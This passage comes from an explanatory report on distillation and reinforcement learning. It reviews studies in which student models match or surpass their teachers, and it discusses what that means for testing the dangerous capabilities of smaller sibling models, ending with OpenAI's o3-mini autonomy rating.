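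That comparison overstates the student's lead, because the researchers had chosen the teacher's settings to suit ensembles. The best ordinary model of the same size had a loss of 3.57, and a student taught by that model reached 3.44, so the fairer lead is 0.13. The models also trained on unusually little text, repeated many times. Lu and Liu used far more text and never repeated it. Their student of 1.7 billion parameters, whose teacher differed only in its random seed, had 1.0% lower perplexity and 1.5% higher average benchmark accuracy than a model trained the ordinary way, both in relative terms. With six times as much text, the gains fell to 0.2% and 1.0%. When the student learned from the teacher's outputs alone, its perplexity was 5.9% worse than after ordinary training.

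A much larger gain comes from training the original network further instead of starting a new one. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, with adjusted settings for randomness. They then trained the same model on those solutions without checking whether they worked. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an open model, improved from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. All six models improved, although the three that reason at length before answering gained only 2.1 to 5.3 points.

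The model can't have learned much programming from this. In one test, the sampling was so random that about 62% of the outputs contained no code, yet training on them still raised the score to 48.1%. Zhang and colleagues argue that some points in a program allow only one correct token while others allow several reasonable approaches, so no single randomness setting suits both. Training, they say, removes unlikely wrong tokens at the first kind of point and keeps the alternatives open at the second. Changing the original model's settings without training got its score no higher than 43.5%. On this account, the original model already had the ability but used it badly.

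Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, directly tested whether self-training adds ability or only brings out existing ability. A model of 4 billion parameters wrote short programs to transform text, an exact checker kept the correct ones, and the model trained on those. With eight attempts per problem, the trained model solved more problems than the original. With 64 attempts, the original solved more in all four training runs. Self-training had made solutions the model could already find more likely without adding new ones, and had apparently made some rarer solutions even less likely. The study was small and covered only one model and one kind of puzzle. Zhang and colleagues' model widened its lead at five attempts, but they did not test it with dozens.

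Self-training doesn't always help. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, trained a mathematical reasoning model on 800 of its own correct answers and found no significant change. When they trained it on correct answers it had written after being shown the solution, its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Those answers were short and confident, with few of the "wait" and "hmm" passages in which the model normally catches its mistakes, and the model learned to write that way even when it didn't have the solution.

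### Small gains and thin margins

Born-again networks disprove the average claim for students as large as their teachers. But a typical gain on CIFAR-100 was about one point, which would break the threshold claim only if the teacher were within about a point of the threshold. A margin that thin would be unsafe even without distillation, since a different random start can move a result by two-thirds of a point. None of these studies measured a dangerous capability, and average error over 100 classes doesn't show whether a student improved evenly or made large gains in only a few classes.

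The 12.9-point gain in programming is more worrying because it exceeds the 10-point cyber margin in the earlier invented example, and programming is closely related to hacking. If Strozzi's result holds more widely, better elicitation from the flagship is part of the answer. A flagship given one attempt per problem could score far below a self-trained copy, but giving the flagship many attempts would show most of what the copy can do. Better elicitation would not reveal new skills the copy gains from other sources, such as reinforcement learning after distillation.

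Most of this evidence concerns students the same size as their teachers, and smaller students outperforming larger teachers is better documented on agent tasks. But in the 2018 results, a small network did beat a much larger one from the same family. The third generation of DenseNet-112-33, with about 6 million parameters, had an error of 16.59%, while the ordinary DenseNet-80-120, with about 50 million, had 16.87%. The small network did better only because the large one had not been distilled in the same way, and a single round of distillation reduced the large network's error to 16.00%. A developer that releases its flagship first and later trains a smaller sibling with an improved method can easily find that the sibling outperforms the flagship.

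## Small agents that passed their teachers during distillation

Born-again networks beat teachers of their own size, usually by about a point. *Beyond the Teacher* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger leads by students roughly a tenth of their teachers' size. These students were agents, models that act in an environment step by step. Their leads appeared partway through training and then shrank.

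### How on-policy distillation works

In ordinary distillation, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote. That text rarely contains a small model's mistakes, so a student that goes wrong early ends up in situations its training never covered. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts instead:

1. The student attempts a task, writing text or choosing actions.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and, at each position, computes its own probabilities for the next token.
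3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at those positions.
4. The updated student makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only whether you won. Ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a strong player grade each of your moves. It also takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models, in which on-policy distillation brought a small model to 74.4% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920.

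The usual loss is

loss = average over contexts c in the student's attempts of KL( S(· | c) ‖ T(· | c) )

where each context c contains the task and everything the student has done so far. The student S comes before the teacher T here, the opposite of the order in ordinary distillation, so this is called the reverse divergence. It mainly penalises tokens that the student rates as likely and the teacher as unlikely. The forward divergence, which Zhong and colleagues used in most of their runs, mainly penalises the student for missing tokens that the teacher rates as likely. As in ordinary distillation, an exact copy of the teacher has the lowest loss, whether or not its attempts succeed.

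### Peaks above the teacher

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on feedback from Qwen3.5-27B, and Gemma-4-E4B, which has about 4 billion effective parameters, on feedback from Gemma-4-31B. They used three sets of simulated tasks, all in text. ALFWorld consists of household chores, WebShop of finding and buying products that fit a description, and ScienceWorld of simple science experiments. These are the success rates, in per cent:

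| Student and tasks | Teacher | Student before | Student's peak | Student at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 80.0 | 11.6 | 86.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 34.1 | 7.9 | 44.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 42.4 | 6.1 | 44.4 | 41.3 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 68.9 | 16.5 | 82.8 | 73.7 |
| Gemma, WebShop | 38.0 | 27.3 | 44.3 | 40.5 |
| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 61.1 | 22.6 | 53.9 | 53.9 |

In five of the six cases, the student passed its teacher by 2.0 to 13.9 points and then lost at least half its lead. Zhong and colleagues call this distillation overshoot. In the sixth case, Gemma on ScienceWorld, the student never caught up.

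The researchers used the test results to find each peak, which favours lucky checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training). Luck could account for the 2-point lead, but it is unlikely to explain the 13.9-point lead, which was measured on 274 tasks and averaged over three training runs. The choice of loss doesn't explain the pattern either, since the Qwen student trained with the reverse divergence peaked at 84.7% on ALFWorld and finished at 82.5%.

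### Repair and erosion

Zhong and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two simultaneous effects of imitation, repair and erosion. Repair makes the student more likely to take good actions that it used to miss. Erosion makes it less likely to take actions that work but that the teacher would rarely choose.

Erosion follows from the loss. As with soft labels, each training step on the forward divergence changes the student's score for a token in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. It therefore lowers the score of any token to which the student assigns a higher probability than the teacher does, even if that token led to success.

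In one ALFWorld task, the Qwen student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. Over 15 updates, its probability of going to the microwave rose from about 0.0001 to 0.87, and it went from failing the task to completing it. Its probability of then heating the apple fell from 0.82 to 0.58, because the teacher gave that action a probability of only 0.076, but this loss was far smaller than the gain from learning to go to the microwave.

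The same was true across the test tasks at first. Between update 5 and the peak at update 15, the Qwen student gained the equivalent of 189 tasks and lost 7. After the peak it gained another 86 but lost 101.

At its peak, each student solved 57.4% of the ALFWorld tasks that its teacher usually failed and more than 93% of those that its teacher usually solved. By the end of training, success on the tasks the teachers usually failed had fallen to 30.9% for Qwen and 38.8% for Gemma, while success on the tasks they usually solved had barely changed.

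To connect erosion with these losses, the researchers took 25 tasks the Qwen student had solved at its peak but later failed, and found the action in each task whose probability had dropped most. The typical drop was 41-fold, compared with 7-fold in tasks the student kept solving. Selecting the action with the largest drop guarantees a big number, so the difference between the two groups is more informative than either figure alone.

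### A model with two decisions

A simple mathematical model in the paper shows how a student can overtake its teacher while becoming more like it all the time. A task requires two correct decisions. The student gets them right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and the teacher with q₁ and q₂, so their success rates are p₁p₂ and q₁q₂. Training changes the student's probabilities at the rate

dpᵢ/dt = λᵢ · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(qᵢ − pᵢ)

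where λᵢ sets how quickly the student learns decision i. The factor (qᵢ − pᵢ) pulls the student towards the teacher. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) makes learning slow when the student's probability is close to 0 or 1.

In the paper's example, the teacher gets each of two decisions right with probability 0.83, so it gets both right 0.83 × 0.83 = 68.9% of the time, the same success rate as the Gemma teacher on ALFWorld. The student starts at 0.99 on the first decision and 0.10 on the second, so it succeeds 9.9% of the time. The learning speeds are λ₁ = 0.025 for the first decision and λ₂ = 1 for the second. The second probability begins rising at a rate of 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.73 = 0.066. The first begins falling at a rate of 0.025 × 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.00004, more than a thousand times more slowly.

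The student therefore fixes its weakness before losing much of its strength. When p₂ is close to 0.83 and p₁ is still close to 0.99, it succeeds about 0.99 × 0.83 = 82% of the time, and the exact solution peaks at 82.0%. The main change after that is that p₁ slowly falls to 0.83, which lowers the success rate to 68.9%.

For a student that starts with lower overall success than its teacher but with one strength (p₁ > q₁) and one weakness (p₂ < q₂), Zhong and colleagues prove that it will pass the teacher at some point if

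λ₂ · q₂(1 − q₂) > λ₁ · q₁(1 − q₁)

Each side of the inequality is the rate at which the student closes the last of its gap with the teacher on that decision, so the weakness has to disappear faster than the strength. In the example, the two sides are 0.141 and 0.0035. The imitation loss falls throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would see no sign of a peak.

The researchers chose the learning speeds to illustrate the effect and did not fit them to data. The model also requires the student to start with a strength, because a student whose two probabilities both begin at or below the teacher's can never pass it. The real students, however, acquired most of their strengths during training. For the Gemma student's successful actions to which the teacher gave a lower probability, the student's median probability was 0.002 before training and 0.88 at the time of the success. Distillation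 had taught the student good choices that the teacher seldom makes. One possible reason is that all of a network's decisions share the same parameters, so a correction in one situation also changes behaviour in others.

### Protecting successful choices

If erosion causes the decline, protecting successful choices should prevent it. Zhong and colleagues tested this with a modified method, Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation (SPOD). When an attempt succeeds, SPOD turns off imitation for any action to which the teacher gives a lower probability than the student does. If the student's probability for such an action falls below 0.5, SPOD trains the student to raise it again. The student learns everything else from the teacher as usual.

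The final SPOD students beat their teachers in all six cases. On ALFWorld, the Gemma student reached 88.9%, 20.0 points above its teacher. Its lead on ScienceWorld was only 0.6 points, and the other four leads were between 10 and 16 points. Every final SPOD student also beat the best checkpoint from ordinary on-policy distillation.

Switching off imitation accounts for most of the improvement. This change alone raised the final ALFWorld score from 80.7% to 87.8% for Qwen and from 73.7% to 87.0% for Gemma. Pushing an action's probability towards 0.5 works poorly alone because imitation moves it back towards the teacher's probability. In a one-decision version of the model, an action that the teacher gives a probability of 0.16 settles at √0.16 = 0.4.

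This experiment is better evidence for erosion than the tracking of lost tasks, because it removes the supposed cause and the decline mostly disappears. But SPOD is not pure imitation, since it uses information about which attempts succeeded. The temporary peaks under ordinary distillation are therefore the real counterexamples to the idea that imitation alone keeps a student below its teacher.

*RetireOPD* removes the teacher partway through training. The student learns from both imitation and rewards until it has stopped getting closer to the teacher and has reached 90% of the teacher's success rate, then continues with rewards alone. On ALFWorld, a 3-billion-parameter teacher with access to written tips succeeded 79.7% of the time. A student of the same size without the tips reached 74.2% by imitation alone and 93.8% with this method.

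### Two ceilings in mathematics

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found no such overshoot when it applied on-policy distillation to mathematics. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the students were Qwen3 models with 4 billion, 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The students trained on 13,597 problems with the reverse divergence and no reward for correct answers. The models answered directly in one set of runs, while in the others they reasoned at length first, having learned the format from worked solutions.

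The researchers then tested the students on two competitions, AIME 2026 and AMC23, and on 200 school-level word problems. They sampled 32 or 48 attempts at each problem, which let them compare a student's accuracy on a single attempt with the share of problems it solved at least once. The table gives averages over the three tests, in per cent. The reasoning students in the table had learned the format from short solutions from an outside source.

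| Mode and student | One attempt, before | Solved at least once, before | One attempt, after | Teacher, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 4B | 42.7 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 59.5 |
| Direct, 1.7B | 29.4 | 64.6 | 44.0 | 59.5 |
| Direct, 0.6B | 4.8 | 51.2 | 32.8 | 59.5 |
| Reasoning, 4B | 53.2 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 85.7 |
| Reasoning, 1.7B | 35.8 | 66.4 | 39.2 | 85.7 |
| Reasoning, 0.6B | 23.8 | 59.1 | 29.4 | 85.7 |

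The paper describes two limits on a student's performance. The first is what the student could already solve before distillation. In all 27 combinations of training route, size and test, the student did worse with a single attempt after distillation than with many attempts before it. Problems that a student had never solved before training contributed at most an eighth of its improvement. The second limit is the teacher's accuracy. From largest to smallest, the students reached 92%, 74% and 55% of that accuracy when answering directly, and 76%, 46% and 34% when reasoning at length.

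The range of problems the students could solve before training can't explain why the larger ones stayed below the teacher in direct mode. Before training, the 4B student could already solve 73.6% of the problems when given many attempts, while the teacher solved 59.5% in one attempt. The student could have passed the teacher without learning to solve any new problems, but it still scored lower.

The smallest reasoning students also had trouble finishing. The 0.6B student ended its reasoning in 58% of training responses during the first five steps but in only 11% during the next five. The teacher rarely corrected this. In a typical response that reached the length limit, it never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million. Some unfinished answers contained the right number, and forcing a related 0.6B model to stop and answer recovered some correct solutions. Part of these students'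 deficit therefore came from failing to give an answer, which better elicitation could partly fix.

Other results in mathematics are similar. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 1.7B student averaged 26.2% on four competitions, against 47.5% for its 4B teacher, and that a 4B student averaged 44.9%, against 62.1% for a 30B teacher. A 30B student nearly matched a mathematics specialist (74.1% against 74.4%), but it had started only about 7 points behind.

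### Why both results can hold

The type of task is probably part of the explanation. In the two-decision model, a student can pass its teacher only by combining strengths, and the benefit grows with the number of decisions. If a teacher gets each of ten decisions right 95% of the time, it completes the whole task 60% of the time. A student that matches it on five decisions and reaches 99% on the other five completes it 74% of the time. On a task with a single decision, the student can't pass the teacher in this model. Mathematical solutions also have many steps, so the number of steps can't be the only difference. But an agent sees the result of each action and often has several routes to its goal, which may leave more room for useful departures from the teacher.

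The agents' teachers were also very uneven. The Gemma teacher solved every ALFWorld task that only required moving an object, but just 35.6% of those that involved cleaning one. Its student reached 74.1% on the cleaning tasks at its peak. However, a student does not always pass a weak teacher. In direct mode, the mathematics teacher scored only 16.3% on AIME 2026, and its best student scored 14.1%.

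Student size matters, but it doesn't explain why the two studies differ, since Zhong and colleagues' 2B student passed its teacher and the 4B mathematics student didn't. Not all agents pass their teachers, either. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same three sets of tasks with a 30B teacher from the Qwen3 family. After ordinary on-policy distillation, a 4B student scored 2 to 3 points below the teacher on each set, and a 1.7B student scored close to zero. The smaller student's early errors led it into situations where the teacher's scores were little help. These results are single scores for each run, so they wouldn't show whether a student had temporarily scored higher.

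The agents' abilities before training seem to have limited them less. Before training, the Qwen student failed every ALFWorld task that involved cleaning, heating or cooling an object, in three rounds of testing. By the end of training, it solved about 70% of them. With dozens of attempts, it might have solved a few before training, but this looks much more like a new ability than anything in the mathematics results.

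Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, suggest a reason. They used random lookup tables as facts and tested students on combining several lookups in a branching order. Students trained with the reverse divergence learned to handle branching patterns they had never seen (79.1% correct, against 0.7% for a control group) but picked up few new facts (13.1% on single lookups). ALFWorld mostly requires putting familiar actions in the right order, which is the kind of skill that transferred. Students trained with the forward divergence learned facts much better, so the limit on learning new facts depends on the training method.

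Whether distillation extends what a student can solve also depends on the domain. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling*, gave students up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, three of four students solved fewer problems after distillation. In programming and factual questions, all four solved more, by 7 to 18 points. With a single attempt, the distilled students still solved fewer problems than they had with many attempts before distillation.

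None of these studies trained the same teacher and student on both kinds of task with the same method, so how much each explanation contributes is unknown. The mathematics study may have missed a short peak, because it checked its students every 20 steps and the Qwen agent peaked at update 15.

### Which checkpoint to test

A checkpoint from the middle of training can be stronger than both the teacher and the finished student. A developer also has the most reason to release that checkpoint, because it does best on the tasks customers care about. If the developer of the Gemma student had tested only the teacher (68.9%) and the final student (73.7%), then released the peak checkpoint (82.8%), the released model would have scored 9.1 points higher than anything the developer had tested.

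Different skills also peak at different times. The Gemma student was best at finding and examining objects at update 15, when it scored 74.2%. Its score on that skill fell to 62.4% by the checkpoint with the best overall result, and to 28.0% by the end, well below the teacher's 46.2%. A dangerous skill could likewise be strongest at a checkpoint with an unremarkable average score. A developer therefore needs to test the exact checkpoint it plans to release, separately in each dangerous domain.

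These experiments used small models on harmless tasks and did not measure any dangerous capability. Zhong and colleagues lacked the computing power to try larger students, so overshoot in a commercial model family is possible but has not been shown. Hacking is the dangerous domain where overshoot seems most plausible, because hacking takes many steps and a capture-the-flag challenge shows automatically whether an attempt succeeded, which is the only extra information SPOD needs. Biology depends more on factual knowledge, which on-policy distillation in its usual form transfers poorly.

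## Training methods that aim past the teacher

A student trained with ordinary on-policy distillation can surpass its teacher, but the lead is accidental and usually temporary. Other methods are designed to produce a lasting one. Some exaggerate what the teacher learned, while others add a source of improvement that doesn't depend on the teacher.

### Extrapolating the teacher's improvement

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation is already a kind of reinforcement learning. They add a third model to the loss, the reference R, which is normally the student as it was before training. Since log R enters once with a plus and once with a minus, it cancels out, and making the student match the teacher turns out to be the same as maximising

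average over the student's answers y of log( T(y | x) / R(y | x) ) − KL( S(· | x) ‖ R(· | x) )

The first term acts as a reward. It is positive for answers that the teacher finds more likely than the reference does, and negative for answers it finds less likely. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference. Ordinary distillation weights the two equally. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a number λ, and when λ is above 1 they call the method reward extrapolation, or ExOPD. Apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the ideal student then satisfies

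log S = log T + (λ − 1) · (log T − log R)

When λ is above 1, the student is trained to move further from the reference than the teacher did, in the same direction. Suppose the reference gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.6. With λ = 1 the ideal student also gives it 0.6, and with λ = 1.25 it gives 0.65. The method does not check which answer is right, so it can also make the student worse than the teacher. If the reference gave the right answer 0.6 and the teacher gave it 0.5, the ideal student with λ = 1.25 would give it 0.47.

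The experiments used λ = 1.25. These are average accuracies, in per cent:

| Student, teacher and subject | Student before | Teacher | Ordinary on-policy distillation | ExOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 4B, mathematics | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| 4B, 4B, programming | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| 4B, 30B, mathematics | 15.4 | 59.7 | 42.6 | 45.3 |
| 1.7B, 30B, mathematics | 8.8 | 59.7 | 23.1 | 25.4 |

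In the first two rows, each teacher is a copy of the student that had gone through reinforcement learning in that row's subject. Both students passed their teachers, by 2.0 and 0.9 points. To test whether the teachers had stopped training too early, Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 46.9%, still below the student, which had needed only 50 steps of ExOPD. Raising λ to 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the scores, probably because the student starts to favor tokens whose reward is mistakenly large.

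The smaller students gained 2 to 3 points from extrapolation but still finished 14 and 34 points behind their teacher. One likely reason is that the differences between a large teacher and a small reference model include much more than the teacher's improvement, such as habits that the small network can't reproduce. Using an earlier version of the teacher as the reference removes some of these other differences, and it helped a 1.7B student learning from 4B teachers. On this evidence, extrapolation gives a student of the same size as its teacher a lead over it about as large as the born-again networks had, but does not take a typical smaller student past its teacher.

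### Borrowing a weaker model's improvement

The same reward can also pass from a weak model to a strong one. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, take a small model before and after reinforcement learning and compute, for each answer,

Δ(y | x) = log T_after(y | x) − log T_before(y | x)

The subtraction removes the small model's existing preferences and leaves what reinforcement learning changed. If that training maximised a reward r with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is T_before multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. The logarithm of the ratio between the two checkpoints' probabilities is then r/β plus a constant, so the original reward can be recovered from the two checkpoints. Direct On-Policy Distillation (Direct-OPD) trains the strong student to raise Δ on its own answers,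 with a penalty for moving away from its own starting point.

The first teacher was a 1.5B model. The table shows percentage scores on the AIME mathematics competitions before and after training. The first row is for the teacher's reinforcement learning, and the other rows are for training with Direct-OPD.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1.5B | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
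| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

Ordinary on-policy distillation from the same teacher lowered the 7B student's AIME 2024 score from 56.7% to about 50%, because it transferred the small teacher's limitations along with its improvement.

Two of the three students already outscored the teacher before training, so only Qwen3-1.7B overtook it. A second, stronger teacher scored 72.5% on AIME 2024, and the students trained with it stayed well below that, with Qwen3-1.7B reaching 59.0% and R1-Distill-7B 61.2%. Direct-OPD therefore improves students but does not guarantee that they surpass the teacher. The signal also becomes unreliable where the student writes text that neither version of the teacher would produce. Training on answers of up to 6,000 tokens gave worse results than limiting them to 2,000.

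For decisions about reduced testing, the compute required matters more than the size of the gains. The transfer took about four hours on eight GPUs, while 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B model took about 320 hours on 32 GPUs. A developer could run reinforcement learning on a small sibling and then use little compute to transfer the improvement to a flagship it had already tested. The flagship's old test results would then no longer describe it or be a sound basis for clearing its siblings.

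### Reinforcement learning after distillation

The usual industrial recipe is simpler. A developer first trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, then continues with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-14B-Thinking is a well-documented case. According to Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, its main teacher was DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model with 671 billion parameters, nearly 50 times as many as the student. The scores are in per cent:

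| Test | Student after distillation | Student at the end | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 66.1 | 77.5 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, easy | 57.7 | 68.9 | 63.9 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, medium | 7.0 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 34.5 | 43.1 | 57.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 |

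The student beat its teacher on all four sets of competition programming problems. Its lead on LiveCodeBench v6 is only about 6 problems out of 454, and test conditions may have differed because the teacher's scores were taken from its developer where available. The 5-point lead on the easy Pro problems is harder to dismiss. The student lost on every other test in the table, including by 14.5 points on software repair. Software repair is arguably closer to real hacking than a programming contest is, since it involves finding faults in large existing codebases.

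Of the 11.5 points the student gained on LiveCodeBench v6, about 9 came from the first stage of training, in which a reward model scored its answers for general quality. That stage made answers less wordy and repetitive, so the student could get further within its length limit. After it, the student roughly matched its teacher on v5 (75.2% against 74.8%). Reinforcement learning on programming problems later added 2.4 points on v6, taking the student past its teacher there too. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better use of skills the student already had.

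A successor model performed almost exactly as well as its teacher. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30B model on programming solutions by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The student scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench v6 and the teacher 87.0%, and both had an estimated rating of 2320 on the Codeforces contest site. The student was slightly behind on the easy and medium problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. It did better when it could run Python code (88.4% on v6), but the comparison includes no such score for the teacher.

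### Merging several specialists

Some developers now use many teachers. They train several copies of one model, each in a different subject, and then distil them all back into the original. During distillation, the student attempts tasks from every subject, and the teacher trained in the relevant subject scores each attempt. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, which had more than ten teachers, among the models made this way.

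Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, merged six specialists into a student of the same size, about 35 billion parameters:

| Capability | Starting model | Specialist | Merged student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Perception | 59.3 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Business tasks with tools | 72.9 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| Business understanding | 76.9 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
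| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| Reasoning in a specific field | 64.5 | 69.6 | 68.8 |
| Average | 70.1 | 73.7 | 73.6 |

The student scored slightly below five of the six specialists in their own subjects. It is still probably the best overall of the seven models, because the specialists' average of 73.7 combines six different models, and none of them scores that well alone. The paper gives no scores for specialists outside their own subjects. If each had stayed at the starting model's level in the other subjects, the best of them would average 70.9, well below the student's 73.6.

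A merged student may also outperform every teacher on a single task if the task needs several skills. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw and then operating a remote machine. One specialist manages the first step 90% of the time and the second 50%, and another specialist does the reverse, so each completes the attack 45% of the time. A student that manages each step 85% of the time is worse at each than the specialist in that step, yet completes the attack 72% of the time. These numbers are invented, and none of the merging studies tested anything like this, but the arithmetic is a reason not to infer a merged model's danger from separate tests of its teachers.

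Merged students can also slightly outperform specialist teachers in the specialists' own fields. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *MOPD* that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash beat its specialists on five of seven tests, by 0.2 to 1.8 points, and lost to them on two, by 0.8 and 2.2 points. They also replaced the mathematics specialist that taught a smaller student with a much stronger outside model, Qwen3-235B. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, and to 0.4% with another version of the loss function, because the outside model behaved too differently from the student for its feedback to be useful. A teacher's strength is therefore a poor guide to how capable its student will be.

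Developers disagree about whether to add rewards at this stage. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialist models with automatic grading switched off, so the student learned only from its teachers. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5 adds a reward for the outcome of each task, so the student is not limited by any one teacher's abilities.

### Why automatic checking matters

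A common method of reinforcement learning, which both Nemotron-Cascade models used, shows how a reward removes that ceiling. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and a program gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ. In programming this is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to

advantage of attempt i = ( rᵢ − average reward ) / ( standard deviation of the rewards )

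If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The formula doesn't involve the teacher, so a working program gets the full reward even if the teacher could never have written it.

The teacher can still limit the student indirectly, through the choice of problems. Wang and colleagues discarded programming problems that DeepSeek-R1-0528 had failed in all eight of its attempts. The student could become more reliable than its teacher on the remaining problems, but it had no practice on harder ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* instead removed problems that GPT-OSS-120B solved every time, which concentrated practice where the teacher was weak.

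*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists correct answers, passed tests, valid proofs and simulator scores among the outcomes that can serve as rewards. Many cyber exercises can easily provide such rewards, since a program can grade millions of attempts at capture-the-flag challenges. Laboratory work mostly can't, because someone has to grow the culture or run the reaction to learn whether a protocol works. A single attempt can take days, and training needs thousands.

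Written questions about biology are a partial exception. More than half of the tasks in one training stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* were multiple-choice questions in science and technical subjects, and a program can mark the answers. Training on such questions might help a student overtake its teacher on a biology quiz without making it any better at guiding someone through an experiment.

### New ability or greater reliability

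The main argument against expecting too much from such training follows from the formula for the advantage. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems just beyond a model's ability therefore provide no signal, even though the model most needs to learn from them. On this view, reinforcement learning mainly makes a model reliable at what it could already do once in many attempts.

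Several recent results support this. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The model's success rate on a single attempt rose by 2.1 points, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that a model solves only occasionally. The model's most common approach to these problems is wrong, and training can commit it to that approach and remove the rarer one that worked. Strozzi found the same pattern in self-training.

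Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model more reliable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend the range of problems a model can solve at all. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), researchers tried to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning by making a base model favour its own likelier answers more strongly. This should have worked if reinforcement learning only improved reliability, but it did not consistently recover the gains on AIME. The question remains open, though for standard training the evidence currently favours greater reliability as the explanation. The Nemotron-Cascade student's large early gains from tidier answers are consistent with this.

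Even if reinforcement learning adds no new ability, it can still take a student past its teacher, because it draws on the student's own latent ability. The 4B mathematics student in *Solving Without Stopping*, for example, already had enough latent ability before any training to surpass its teacher. Giving the flagship many attempts might not reveal such a lead, since the two models may be able to solve different problems. A developer would have to give the sibling many attempts as well.

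Greater reliability is also dangerous in itself when a task has many steps, because small gains at each step multiply into a much better chance of completing the whole task. It helps an attacker less if they can retry freely than if they have only one chance before the defenders notice.

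## o3-mini and o1: a small model that reached a risk level first

Reinforcement learning can make a small model a strong programmer, and this raised the risk rating of OpenAI's o3-mini, a small, cheap model that reasons at length before answering. In the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card*, a report on the safety tests done before the model's release in January 2025, OpenAI (2025) rated it Medium for "Model Autonomy", the ability to carry out long technical tasks unsupervised. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI had rated the larger o1 Low eight weeks earlier.

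This case tests whether a developer can infer a small model's risk from a larger model it has already assessed. It does not compare a student with its teacher, since OpenAI does not say that o1 taught o3-mini. o3-mini also belongs to a later generation of models, so it probably benefited from better training methods.

### The rating scale

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of risk (Low, Medium, High and Critical) in cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. A model was rated Low for autonomy if it could only take single steps when instructed. It was rated Medium if it could reliably chain varied actions and acquire resources, or if, "with basic scaffolding", it could complete well-specified coding tasks on a simple codebase. It was rated High if it could do open-ended machine-learning work on a production codebase that would bring a model significantly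 closer to improving itself.

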